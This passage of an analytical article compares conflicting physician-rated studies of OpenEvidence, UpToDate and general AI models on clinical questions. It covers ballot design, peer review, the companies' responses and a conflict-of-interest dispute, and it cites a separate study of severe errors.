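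How the researchers obtained OpenEvidence's answers may matter as much. At NYU they had to type each question into the website by hand and save the answer. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API, partly because copying from the website can cut off text or spoil its formatting. If that happened at NYU, it could explain some of the complaints about disorganised answers. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician interviewed by Spichak, said he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because its layout suits clinicians. His view is hard to reconcile with a clarity score of 2.84 unless NYU's raters saw something different.

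#### What the two ballots rewarded

One of the four qualities in the NYU study was clarity, on which OpenEvidence did worst. Two of the five dimensions in Feng and colleagues' study concerned sources, the main selling point of a product that searches medical journals. Each ballot therefore gave extra weight to something that favoured its winner, though a doctor could reasonably care about all of these qualities.

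The two ballots share two criteria, correctness and completeness. The results on correctness differ less than the headline findings suggest. The NYU researchers described OpenEvidence as comparable to the general models on correctness, while in the second study it won on accuracy, with many ties and few strong preferences. Some of that difference could come from the method, because side-by-side comparison can reveal a small advantage that separate ratings on a four-point scale would miss.

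The conflicting results on completeness are harder to explain. NYU's physicians cited incomplete content 15 times for OpenEvidence and four to eight times for each general model. In the second study, OpenEvidence led on completeness by 30.9 points. Different ballots might change the size of a gap, but there is no obvious reason they would reverse it. Different questions or changes to the product are more likely causes.

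Feng and colleagues also point out that they had 149 physicians and NYU had 12, whom they describe as all from one institution. All twelve ranked the two groups of systems in the same order, so the small number matters less than it seems. The single institution could matter more. If the twelve used the hospital's GPT every day, they may have been as accustomed to its style as OpenEvidence's users were to OpenEvidence's style, and the NYU study did not compare users with non-users.

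To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put both sets of questions to the same versions of the systems, through the same kind of access. Half of each physician panel would then rate the answers on the NYU scale, and the other half would vote on them in pairs. NYU would have to share its 100 questions.

### What the peer reviewers objected to

The first version of the NYU paper (Vishwanath and Oermann, 2025) tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only MedQA and HealthBench, without the physicians' ratings. A single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the HealthBench answers.

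One of the two peer reviewers thought the paper's flaws "cannot be resolved through incremental revision alone". The reviewer's main objection was circularity, since OpenAI had developed HealthBench, the grader and one of the leading models. The reviewer also objected that models might have been trained on the public questions, that APIs and websites are not comparable, and that the paper had no blinded judgments by physicians. The other reviewer was more favourable, but also wanted a clearer warning about OpenAI's connection to HealthBench.

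In a substantial revision, the researchers added the 100 private questions and the physicians' ratings, and replaced GPT-4.1 as judge with a panel of three models that decided by majority. They removed claims about how many doctors use the clinical products, dropped tests that treated two products and three models as representative of their categories, and limited a conclusion about specialisation to "particular tasks". They acknowledged that the panel only partly solved the circularity problem, because its three judges were also the three general models being tested.

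In the second round, the same reviewer argued that the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence, and the researchers agreed. The paper's title still refers to "Medical Benchmarks", though, and most of its 1,100 questions come from the two sets that the researchers now treat as supplementary or acknowledge may have leaked into training.

The reviewer also asked whether the researchers could match the answers' length or format. They declined, arguing that layout and wordiness are part of what a clinician gets from each system. That is a good argument for a comparison of finished products, but it assumes that the raters saw the products' real layout. The researchers also said they had not assessed citation quality and left that to future work, so a doctor who uses OpenEvidence mainly to find references would learn little from the NYU ratings about how well it does that.

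### The companies' response

OpenEvidence attacked the paper on LinkedIn and X. In a post that Adam Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, the company argued that general models had already been exposed to the public questions and answers. It also objected to HealthBench's scoring, citing an answer of its own that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Finally, it said the researchers had added the physicians' ratings only after reviewers criticised the original tests. Kucharski checked the review record and confirmed that reviewers had raised such concerns and that the researchers added the ratings later.

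These criticisms are strong against the two public tests but weak against the physicians' ratings, because the 100 questions had never been public and the physicians were not following OpenAI's rubrics. Adding a better test at reviewers' request is also how peer review is supposed to work. OpenEvidence also objected that the researchers had not clearly explained how they selected the 100 questions, and outsiders can't check the selection without the full set.

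Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company rejected the premise of tests whose answers a model may have memorised. That September, however, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). MedQA is one of the two public tests that OpenEvidence had criticised NYU for using.

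UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, responded more mildly. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Palmer that the study had not investigated enough to say that general models perform better. In a statement to Spichak, UpToDate called the sample limited and non-reproducible, and said the study lacked "a rigorous clinical reference standard". That last criticism also applies to the study that OpenEvidence won, because both studies relied on physicians' own judgments and did not check the answers against an agreed standard of correct care.

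#### The conflict-of-interest allegation

OpenEvidence also accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claimed on X that they had asked to use its API to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that after OpenEvidence refused, "this paper coincidentally appeared". It sent *Nature Medicine*'s editors a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology.

Oermann told Spichak that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed relevant interests in line with NYU's and the journal's policies, but declined to comment further. They had submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it appeared. That date doesn't show whether the allegation is true, because the allegation depends on when the researchers asked for access and why. Kucharski noted that some of OpenEvidence's claims concern private events that outsiders can't verify.

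Even if the allegation were true, a grudge could not have directly influenced the physicians' scores, because they rated the answers blind. It could have influenced the choice of questions or the care taken in copying answers from the website. Publishing the 100 questions and all the answers would make that much easier to rule out.

### OpenEvidence's role in the second study

The second study has a clearer commercial interest behind it. OpenEvidence proposed it, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It planned the data collection with two of the researchers. Palmer says it first contacted them around 15 June, and Feng and colleagues report that the survey emails started going out on 16 June. That left outsiders very little time to question the design.

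The blinded analysis, which the researchers fixed in advance, protects against a statistician favouring OpenEvidence, but it can't correct for earlier decisions about which questions to include. Outsiders can put the 620 published questions to the same general models and check whether the published answers are typical, but they can't do this for OpenEvidence because the product has since changed.

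The researchers also acknowledge that all the questions came from one week and that there are too few to compare the systems within a single specialty. They add that a specialist who reads a question at home lacks the context of the doctor who asked it beside a patient. They gave the general models little instruction on how to answer a clinician, so a hospital that writes good instructions for a general model might get better answers than the ones OpenEvidence beat.

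### A third comparison

A study called NOHARM instead measured how often each system's advice could seriously harm a patient. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network used 1,100 real cases and about 13,000 physician annotations, according to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026). Like the NYU study, NOHARM did not use pairwise votes.

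The results, published on 13 July, favoured the clinical products. Palmer reports that four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for the general models. The four clinical products did not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount. Across all systems, 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions. A voter comparing two answers could easily miss an omission if both left out the same warning.

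NYU's physicians found no significant difference in harmful content, but 100 questions are too few to rule one out. If one system made severe errors in 4% of cases and another in 9%, a study of that size would usually not find a significant difference. NOHARM is therefore better evidence about severe errors, and its results favour the specialised products.

This study also has weaknesses. At first the researchers had no API access to the best-known clinical products, so they tested them by hand on 100 questions and shared each company's results with that company. By the time they ran the API tests, they had also published sample cases, the grading rubric and their code, which might have helped a company prepare. In a dispute over the score of a rival, Doximity, Nadler complained to Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let AI systems "ask for 're-tests'". The API results do not include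 UpToDate's product.

All three studies describe systems that their makers have since updated or replaced. OpenEvidence released three new models for US clinicians in September, as Bruce reports, so neither June study tested the version a hospital would choose today.
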